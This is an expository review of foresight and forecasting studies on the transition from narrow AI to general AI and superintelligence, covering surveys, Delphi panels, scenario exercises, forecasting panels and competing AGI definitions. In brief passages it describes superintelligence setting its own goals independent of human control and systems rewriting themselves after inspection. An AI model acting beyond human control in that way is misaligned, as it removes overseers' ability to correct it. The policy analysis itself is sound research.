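# Foresight studies on the path from narrow to general AI and on when machines surpass humans

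## What a foresight study is and what it asks about AI

A foresight study is an organised attempt to map possible futures so that people can prepare for them. Governments run such studies on subjects such as taxation, energy and defence, and in the past few years a growing number have dealt with artificial intelligence. The AI studies examine a change from narrow to general AI that may already be under way. Narrow AI is built for one task or a small range of tasks, while general AI, or AGI, performs at human level or above across most cognitive tasks. Researchers want to know how the change could happen, what could delay it, when it might happen, and whether machines would go on to surpass people at everything.

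Foresight units in governments, international bodies and think tanks approach these questions by describing several possible futures, usually without giving probabilities, while forecasting groups collect probabilities and dates.

### Foresight and forecasting

*Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (OECD, 2019) defines forecasting as an attempt to predict a single correct version of the future, and foresight as work with several plausible futures, chosen for their usefulness in making robust policy. This definition of forecasting is a little narrow, since most forecasters now give a spread of probabilities. Usage has also changed since *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), which used "forecasting" for the mapping of possible futures, roughly what the OECD means by foresight. A more practical distinction is that a forecast can turn out wrong on a known date,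 while a scenario, a coherent description of one plausible future, can only turn out implausible or unhelpful.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios for how capable AI will be at the end of 2030, ranging from a plateau near the 2025 level to systems that broadly surpass people. Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities and thought the evidence too thin to discount any of the four. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) were asked much the same question, but they had to read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and assign a probability to each. A ministry redesigning unemployment insurance can test its draft against all four OECD scenarios to find where it would fail. To decide how much money to set aside for the most extreme scenario, the ministry needs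 probabilities like the panel's.

Foresight practitioners have a principled reason for not giving probabilities. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK's Government Office for Science distinguished risk from deep uncertainty, which no amount of data or calculation will resolve, and put likelihoods outside the scope of its work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, add the more practical objection that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given policy would change that probability. (Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's staff directed and checked it.) But readers given four futures will weight them anyway, perhaps equally or perhaps favouring the middle, and a document without probabilities gives them no way to notice this.

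### Expert surveys

The simplest method is to ask people who know the field. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey in a series by the research group AI Impacts. The survey went to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered.

A question about dates works as follows. The researchers define a milestone, such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and name the year by which they would assign each. Others get three time spans and state the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Either way each person supplies three points, and the researchers fit a smooth curve to them, a gamma distribution. If $F_i(t)$ is person $i$'s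 probability that the milestone has arrived by year $t$, the group's curve is the plain average over all $n$ people,

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t),$$

and the headline date is the year in which $F(t)$ reaches 50%. It need not be anybody's own answer.

The two wordings are logically equivalent but produce different curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the 2023 round, people who answered for fixed years put even odds of HLMI twice as far into the future as people who answered for fixed probabilities. Nobody knows which wording gives the better forecast, so the researchers average the two. The headline date therefore depends partly on how the questions are worded.

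Survey results also depend on who replies. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues left the topic out of the invitation and later compared respondents with a random sample of people who had not answered. The two groups differed little in citations, seniority, gender or country, so a large bias from those traits is unlikely. The comparison can't rule out that people with strong views about AI were more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues also concede in the later paper that AI researchers, though experts in AI, may have no particular skill at forecasting.

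### The Delphi method

In a survey, each person answers once, alone. The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the late 1950s, lets experts respond to one another without meeting, so that persuasive speakers and reluctance to back down in public have less influence. Participants answer anonymously in rounds, and between rounds the organisers send them a summary of the group's answers and reasons.

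Gordon and Helmer ran six such panels, each of which filled in four questionnaires about two months apart. Their science panel began by listing breakthroughs that seemed urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, and the organisers condensed the answers into 49 items. In the second round, each expert spread probabilities over time for every item. The organisers could then find the year by which each expert gave the item even odds, and the median and quartiles of those years for the group. In the third, they reported where the experts agreed and asked the outliers for their reasons. In the fourth, they shared the minority's reasons and asked again. For chemical control of heredity, the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1989–2015, and then to 1990–2010.

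Gordon and Helmer cautioned that some of that narrowing might have occurred because they had sharpened the wording along the way, and that the panel's membership had changed. Ten years later Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also for RAND, judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted people to stop using it until experiments had established its principles. Experts may converge because they have heard a better argument or because they have drifted towards the median, and the final quartiles look the same in both cases, so convergence alone does not show progress towards the truth.

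The real-time version has no rounds. Participants fill in an online questionnaire, see the group's current answers and arguments next to their own, and revise their answers as often as they like. *Energy forecasts using a "Roundless" approach to running a Delphi study* (Gordon, 2007) found the results about as rich as those of the slower method, though Gordon also invented the real-time version. Its main user is The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, which has applied it to the governance of general AI. In that work, it yields mainly ratings of possible rules and institutions rather than dates.

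### Scenario exercises

The British scenarios of 2023 are a good example, because the Government Office for Science has explained how it made them. Officials and more than 70 experts first identified five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. They wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030, which gave $2^5 = 32$ combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and discarded the inconsistent combinations, a procedure known as morphological analysis, which left thirteen. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the office turned each into a narrative. The office assumed in all five that the British government would take no new action, so that departments could test their own policies against them.

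Each of these steps requires judgement, and researchers sometimes choose for reasons other than plausibility. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) started from 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, which gives 512 combinations to prune. CFG dropped the future in which powerful open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. Its researchers did not think this unlikely, but they wanted a manageable set and misuse was more relevant to policymakers. Counting scenarios therefore can't show how likely an outcome is, even if four out of five in a collection end badly.

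### Forecasting panels

A forecasting panel repeatedly asks the same people what will happen by specific dates and scores their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes one such panel, LEAP. It has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters, people selected for their record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event occurs and 0.04 if it doesn't.

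One LEAP question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. The superforecaster Dan Mayland first considered the institute's rules. It recognises a solution only after at least two years in print, so a proof had to appear before the end of 2025 to count by 2027, and Mayland lowered his forecast for that date to 2%. For 2030, he considered how long such problems usually remain unsolved, how fast AI was improving on mathematical tests, and how seriously to take a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. He then imagined that his forecast had been wrong and asked why. His final forecast for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median.

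Clay's rules make that question scoreable, but "Will progress be rapid?" is harder to score because people may still disagree in 2030 about what happened. The institute therefore asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute's report at first presented that figure as the probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal showed why the two differ in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose, adapting titotal's numbers, that an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if it happens and 20% to say so if it doesn't. The expected share is then $0.23 \times 0.9 + 0.77 \times 0.2 \approx 0.36$, well above the expert's actual belief. The institute corrected its wording and defended the use of scoreable questions. The remedy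 titotal proposed, asking experts directly for their belief as well as for something scoreable, seems right and adds only one question.

### Trend extrapolation

The remaining method does not need a panel. An analyst fits a curve to several years of measurements and extends it. A popular measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The testing organisation METR tracks it for software engineering at a 50% success rate. If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, it is $H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$ after $t$ months.

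The projection depends on the doubling time $d$. Hobbs and colleagues, using information up to October 2025, give a doubling time of seven months. The Government Office for Science, also citing METR, reports that the horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. At the seven-month pace, 4 minutes would have grown to only about 40, so the choice of which period to fit matters. As the office also points out, a trend in software tasks does not automatically carry over to work such as nursing or plumbing.

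### What current AI is and how people measure it

Most of what these studies count comes from how developers build current AI systems. Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and run a training process that changes them little by little as the model works through data, so that it gets better at some objective. Training and using the model both take computing power, or compute. According to figures that Hobbs and colleagues cite, the compute behind the leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, while parameters and training data have each grown about 2.5-fold a year.

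Developers paid for that growth because researchers had found that models improve fairly predictably as parameters, data and compute increase together. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, though they are laws only in the sense that they have held so far. Much of the disagreement about general AI is about how much further they will hold, and whether better scores mean that models have the abilities people care about.

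Researchers use benchmarks to see whether a model has improved. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule and often a human score for comparison. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that top models score too high for the test to separate them, and some test questions leak into the training data. Since about 2024, developers have also turned chatbots into agents, systems that plan and act over many steps to pursue a goal with little human help. The length of the job an agent can finish, called its time horizon, is a better measure of its ability than the share of exam questions it gets right, which is why many recent studies use it.

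In December 2026 the leading systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI systems had already reached gold-medal level in 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for pre-university students, and at the world finals of a programming contest for university teams. Ability is still uneven across domains, and the Government Office for Science described progress as "jagged" as recently as June.

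### From conference polls to official scenarios

Expert forecasts of when machines will match or surpass humans date back to at least the 1960s. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer's automation panel estimated when a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. In the early 1970s, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects these early efforts and lists little else before 2006, when participants at a Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary voted on such questions with wireless handsets.

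The next polls were small and sampled only people at conferences. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published one in 2011, with 21 respondents from a conference on general AI. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom questioned 35 people at another conference the same year. Müller and Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to improve on these polls in 2012 and 2013 by writing to four groups, including the 100 most cited authors in AI. They received 170 replies from about 550 people and published a short account in 2014. Two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised, and these replied at much higher rates than the others.

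AI Impacts ran larger surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It recruited researchers who had published at major AI conferences, and 2,778 took part in the third survey. The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from LEAP in November 2025.

Governments took up the subject late, mostly by writing scenarios. The Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026, working with the government's AI Security Institute and its science and technology department. CFG's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and the OECD's paper came out in February 2026. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* is a three-phase study. First, 55 leading figures gave their views on 22 questions. Then 335 people from 65 countries assessed possible regulations and models of global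 governance, and finally five authors wrote scenarios to 2035. Because of that work, the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly asked Jerome Glenn, one of the five, to form and chair an expert panel on general AI.

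## Narrow, general and better than human: what the terms measure

Glenn's panel and the surveys before it don't all define general AI the same way, and a date for general AI applies only to the definition used. Anyone who defines the term has to decide how many tasks the machine must do, which people it must match, whether physical work counts, how reliable and cheap the machine must be, and whether it must keep learning after release. "Better than humans" involves most of the same choices, because a machine can beat the average adult long before it beats the best specialist.

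In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for one of Ben Goertzel's books. Researchers have since used it for very different levels of ability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one definition that requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, and another that requires AI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans.

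*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more radical objection that "human level" has no fixed reference point, since people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks. The objection is fair when a study uses the phrase without defining it, but several studies answer it by naming a population and a percentile.

### Kinds of machine and shares of work

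The Millennium Project's 2024 briefing *AGI Background* sorts AI into narrow, general and super by how a machine behaves. Narrow AI, which includes today's generative AI, is a pre-trained tool. General AI would act more like an agent, rewrite its own code, find novel solutions to novel problems and learn from moment to moment. Superintelligence would emerge from general AI and set its own goals, independent of human control.

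This scheme uses neither percentiles nor a list of tasks. A system that outperformed every lawyer and physician would still be narrow if it stopped learning on release, and one far beyond any human would not count as superintelligence as long as it pursued only the goals people gave it. These distinctions make sense for an organisation concerned with licences and treaties, since one inspection can't certify a machine that keeps rewriting itself. But they are of little use to a forecaster who wants to know how much work the machine can do.

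The Government Office for Science describes AI's ability by the share of cognitive tasks at which it matches or outperforms humans. In the slowest of its three trajectories to 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of tasks. In the middle one, it matches most humans at most tasks and outperforms them in certain domains. In the fastest, it outperforms experts at virtually all tasks. Between the middle and fastest trajectories, both the share of tasks and the level of human ability used for comparison rise, so a system that beats experts at 60% of tasks and fails at the rest fits neither description well. The wording suits workshops, where officials need descriptions they can remember, but it is too imprecise to test a forecast against.

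### The OECD's nine scales

Hobbs and colleagues use nine indicators that the OECD built with AI researchers and psychologists. They are language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking (including knowing what one does not know); knowledge, learning and memory; vision; physical manipulation; and robotic intelligence (the ability to act as an autonomous agent in a natural environment). Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is human level. Most combine several dimensions. Social interaction has seven, including embodiment and social memory.

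In OECD ratings that are now two years old, the leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator. Large language models scored about 3 on the language scale because they had excellent access to world knowledge but struggled with reasoning and did not adapt after training.

Hobbs and colleagues concede that definitions of AGI vary, and offer one that requires at least human level on all nine indicators. Two of the nine need a body, so a disembodied system could do all the world's office work and science and still not qualify. But requiring every indicator avoids averaging the levels. An average would mean little because the levels are ranks, and the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. The definition's weak point is level 5, because no percentile is given for "human level".

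### DeepMind's grid of depth and breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and proposed a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance, and the grid divides it into narrow and general. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills.

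| Level | Performance compared with people | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators such as DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
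| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may do better on some. In September 2023, ChatGPT and its rivals wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but did most other things at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues classed them as "Emerging AGI". They listed no general system at a higher level. At the top level, a general system outperforms everybody, which they call artificial superintelligence.

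Morris and colleagues do not require a general AI to have a body, although physical skills would make it more general. They also do not require anyone to deploy it, because law and custom can keep a capable machine out of use. They decline to say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite being inconsistent across tasks.

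### Profiles of mental ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities worth ten percentage points each, and a system that scores all 100 is AGI. The paper draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which came out of more than a century of work by psychologists to sort human abilities by how test results vary together.

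GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
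| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could durably learn from recent experience. Developers work around this with very long inputs, letting a model reread an entire codebase each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality, because long inputs fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A sceptic could object that an employer doesn't care whether an assistant remembers a project or rereads the file, provided the work is good. This objection is much more convincing for short jobs than for long ones.

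Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a choice. Their tests exclude motor skills, and the score doesn't measure economic usefulness, so a score of 57% doesn't mean a model can do 57% of a person's job.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a different list of ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They want evaluators to give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Evaluators would then report where each system falls in the human distribution for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark and note that there are still few good tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

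Their standard is lower than the DeepMind grid's for any task that takes training. For example, the median programmer writes far better code than the median adult with a secondary education, since most such adults write none.

Legg, who worked on both DeepMind frameworks, uses a simpler test in interviews. On *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*, Legg set the bar for "minimal AGI" at "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do", after using nearly the same words on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and that superintelligence would lie beyond it. But Morris and colleagues, including Legg, had already pointed out that an older version of the definition leaves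 open which tasks and which people it refers to.

### Better and cheaper at work

Economists and survey researchers tend to define general AI by jobs. OpenAI's charter, which Morris and colleagues quote, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition makes money a natural measure, but it leaves out abilities that no one pays for directly and doesn't make clear whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

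The survey milestones are stricter. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted as a juror, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both milestones include all physical work, such as nursing and plumbing. Because occupations are made up of tasks, HLMI should bring FAOL with it, yet respondents placed FAOL decades later. Evidently people picture something different when they think of whole jobs, even when the milestones are defined for them.

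The most exact job-based definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a round of LEAP from April and May 2026. Under this definition, a commercially available AI system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, so the threshold does not rise if better AI tools improve professionals' performance.

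A footnote to the same article describes the milestone as the first year a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This wording sets a much higher human standard than the long version and has no cost limit, so the long version is the better one to quote with the forecast.

None of these definitions specifies a failure rate, although the length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the success rate required. The 12-hour time horizon that the best models had reached by February 2026 was for a 50% success rate. When the LEAP round opened in April, their time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, about one-eighth as long. Because errors compound, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes has about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps in a row ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$).

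### Beyond the best humans

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways AI could exceed people. Quantitative superiority means doing intellectual work that humans can already do, but faster, on a larger scale or more accurately. Qualitative superiority means doing intellectual work that humans can't do at all. Morris and colleagues suggest decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as possible examples. In the OECD paper's superintelligence variant, AI exceeds level 5 on seven indicators and only equals people on the other two, physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

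Quantitative superiority is easy to test because people have done the same task, and their times and error rates can be compared with the system's. Qualitative superiority has no human score for comparison, so observers would have to judge the results, perhaps without being able to follow how the system reached them. The distinction also blurs in extreme cases, such as a system doing in a week what would take a research institute a century, because humans could do that work in theory but not in practice.

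Other definitions set different thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues require AI to greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. AI Impacts asked about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" and explained that this could mean vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so a machine no more skilled than an ordinary worker would qualify if it cost a thousandth as much. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* sets "full" AGI at or above the level of top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that no individual human has this kind of intelligence, only large groups of experts. It reserves "superintelligence" for systems beyond that level. A system slightly better than the best human at nearly everything would be a superintelligence in the DeepMind grid but only AGI under this definition.

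### One invented system, many verdicts

Suppose a company sells a system that has no physical body but outperforms professionals at the 95th percentile on 92% of the tasks in every desk occupation. Running it costs eight times as much as paying a person to do the same work. It can follow new instructions within a session but keeps nothing afterwards, so it never learns a job the way a new employee does.

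| Definition | Human yardstick | Physical work | Cost limit | Lasting learning | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Millennium Project: general AI | No percentile | Not mentioned | None | Required | No, it is narrow |
| Government Office for Science: fastest trajectory | Experts | Excluded | None | Not mentioned | Borderline |
| Hobbs and colleagues: AGI variant | Human level | Included | None | Required | No |
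| Morris and colleagues: Expert AGI | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Not required | None | New skills, retention not specified | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | Well-educated adult | Excluded | None | Required | No, 90% at most |
| AI Impacts: HLMI | Human workers | Included | Below human cost | Not mentioned | No |
| AI Impacts: FAOL | Human workers | Included | Below human cost | Not mentioned | No |
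| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI in LEAP | 90th percentile of professionals | Excluded | Five times human cost | Not mentioned | No |
| Legg: minimal AGI | Typical people | Excluded | None | Unclear | Probably |

The invented system qualifies most clearly under the DeepMind grid, though even that depends on how one reads "learning new skills". A lenient reading, which doesn't require the system to retain what it learns, seems correct, because Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as general although those models retained nothing from their conversations. Burnell and colleagues, writing at the same company three years later, are stricter. They write that robust behaviour requires a system to learn and retain knowledge over time, so the invented system would fall below the human median on learning or memory and show what they call significant cognitive weaknesses. Legg's definition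 of minimal AGI is similarly ambiguous, since remembering last week's work is something people can typically do.

Small changes reverse some of the answers. If the company cuts its price by three-eighths, to five times the cost of a person, the system becomes AGI under the LEAP definition without gaining any abilities. A working long-term memory would lift the 90% ceiling in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues but not lower the price. Neither change would satisfy HLMI, which also requires the remaining 8% of desk tasks, all physical tasks and a cost below a worker's wage.

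It also matters that the 92% applied to every occupation. If it were instead an average over 20 equally large occupations, with 96% in 18 of them and 56% in the other two, the system would fail the LEAP test whatever its price. The figures in headlines about "most tasks" are nearly always averages.

### Hard cases

Most schemes make a chess engine easy to classify. Stockfish beats every human, and Morris and colleagues put it at their highest level of performance, but it remains narrow because it can only play chess. Definitions based on money are less reliable for distinguishing narrow from general systems. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, has proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. A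 specialised trading program might pass either test while being as narrow as Stockfish. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point with the iPhone, which earns billions without being intelligent.

Existing models have uneven, or "jagged", abilities, which makes them harder to classify. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The paper argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively when its reliability varies from task to task and users can't tell where it will fail.

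How a definition treats such a model depends on the arithmetic. If $s_i$ is the system's score on ability $i$ as a percentage of full marks, Hendrycks and colleagues report the mean,

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i,$$

whereas the OECD paper's AGI variant depends on the lowest score, $\min_i s_i$. For GPT-5 the mean is 57% and the minimum is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues see the danger and warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. At a score of 100% the two methods agree, but on the way there a mean can rise for years while the worst weakness stays where it was.

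Most people would fail a test that judges them by their weakest faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the human median on all ten faculties as one that matches at least half of the sample, but that is true only of each faculty separately. If the ten faculties were independent, only $1/2^{10}$ of people, about one in a thousand, would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is larger, but it must be well under half. A machine that meets this standard is therefore more evenly able than most people. No human has ever met the LEAP definition, which requires 90th-percentile performance in every desk occupation.

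The hardest case is a large collection of specialised systems. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI need not be a single, human-like agent. Many separate services, each built for a bounded task such as translation or circuit design, could together cover nearly everything people want done. Some of them would develop new services, so the collection could grow to meet new demands. He called this comprehensive AI services.

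Definitions differ on whether a collection of specialised machines would count as general AI. HLMI requires that "machines" can do every task, and FAOL that machines could be built for any occupation, so one specialised machine per job would satisfy either. The LEAP definition uses the singular, "a commercially available AI system". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) insists on a single system and points out that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. In the case it discusses, OpenAI had reported that an internal model generated a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the released model GPT-6 Astra then formalised it. Independent experts had not yet examined the proof when the society wrote.

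Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and would test a system as a whole, with its built-in tools and modules, because outsiders often can't separate the parts and because the human brain has modules too. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. The AGI Society's report gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goals without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

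If a single interface passes each request to the right service, a customer can't tell Drexler's collection from one general system, so its internal structure is a poor reason to deny that it is general. A better test is whether it can handle a task for which no service exists yet. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites the AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. By that standard, a fixed catalogue of services is still narrow AI, however many tasks it covers. Drexler's full proposal includes services that develop new ones, so its generality depends on how long a new service takes and how much human help it needs. A collection that can add one in an hour without help learns faster than any employee, but if that takes a team of engineers a year, the engineers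 are supplying the generality. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed did not know whether general or specialised systems would dominate, and thought a mixture plausible.

### A threshold or a matter of degree

Morris and colleagues grade performance in steps but classify generality only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead propose five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the schemes, these levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to be right that breadth comes in degrees. A narrow system in the DeepMind grid may handle a set of tasks, and that set can grow one task at a time without any single addition making the system general. Morris and colleagues partly acknowledge this by leaving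 open what share of tasks is required.

The effects of a gradual change can still be abrupt. Suppose AI takes over a fraction $f$ of the hours in a job, needs no human time to do so, and leaves the rest to a person working at the old speed. Output per person can then rise by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

When 92% of a job is automated, the limit is 12.5. At 99% it is 100, and at 100% there is no limit because the job no longer needs a person. The last few percentage points raise the limit more than all the earlier ones, which is a good reason to use "every" in the definition of HLMI and to be wary of other definitions that use "most".

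Cost and learning have thresholds too. An employer who gains nothing in speed or quality has a strong reason to buy a system at half a worker's wage, but none at twice the wage. Morris and colleagues suggest that progress towards the next level may accelerate once systems can learn new skills. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a general technology transforms a society only if it also keeps improving, spreads through the economy and gives rise to complementary inventions.

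These thresholds could come in any order. A ministry planning for unemployment needs to know when AI will do nearly all of a job for less than a worker's wage. A licensing authority needs to know when systems will begin to change themselves after inspection, which could happen many years earlier or later.

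## Scenarios of the path from narrow to general AI

If ability, low cost and lasting learning can arrive in any order, governments have no single route to general AI to plan for. Foresight teams therefore describe several routes. The British government and the OECD vary how fast AI improves across their scenarios, The Millennium Project varies how well the world governs AI, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) includes a scenario in which AI stays narrow. The British and OECD teams call all their scenarios plausible, which is a weaker claim than calling them likely.

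### Six uncertainties and five stories

The British scenarios of June 2026 are based on a framework developed in 2023 for *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), published by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science). Officials listed 27 open questions about AI, such as whether anyone would be able to interpret the models and whether compute would run short, and grouped them into five critical uncertainties. Each uncertainty became an axis with two extremes, giving 32 possible combinations, and an expert vote helped to decide which five became scenarios. GO-Science admitted that the axes were unrealistically binary, but they narrowed the number of possibilities, and the writers restored nuance when they drafted the narratives.

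For the new set, the Government Office for Science kept the headings but split labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a separate question from how it affects their jobs. This gave six uncertainties, each with a scale from 1 to 5. Taking only the two ends of each scale would allow 64 combinations, but the office reports no second round of elimination. It updated the axes and rewrote the scenarios, four of which are based on scenarios from 2023. The futures that British departments study therefore still depend largely on a vote taken before most people had heard of AI agents.

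| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

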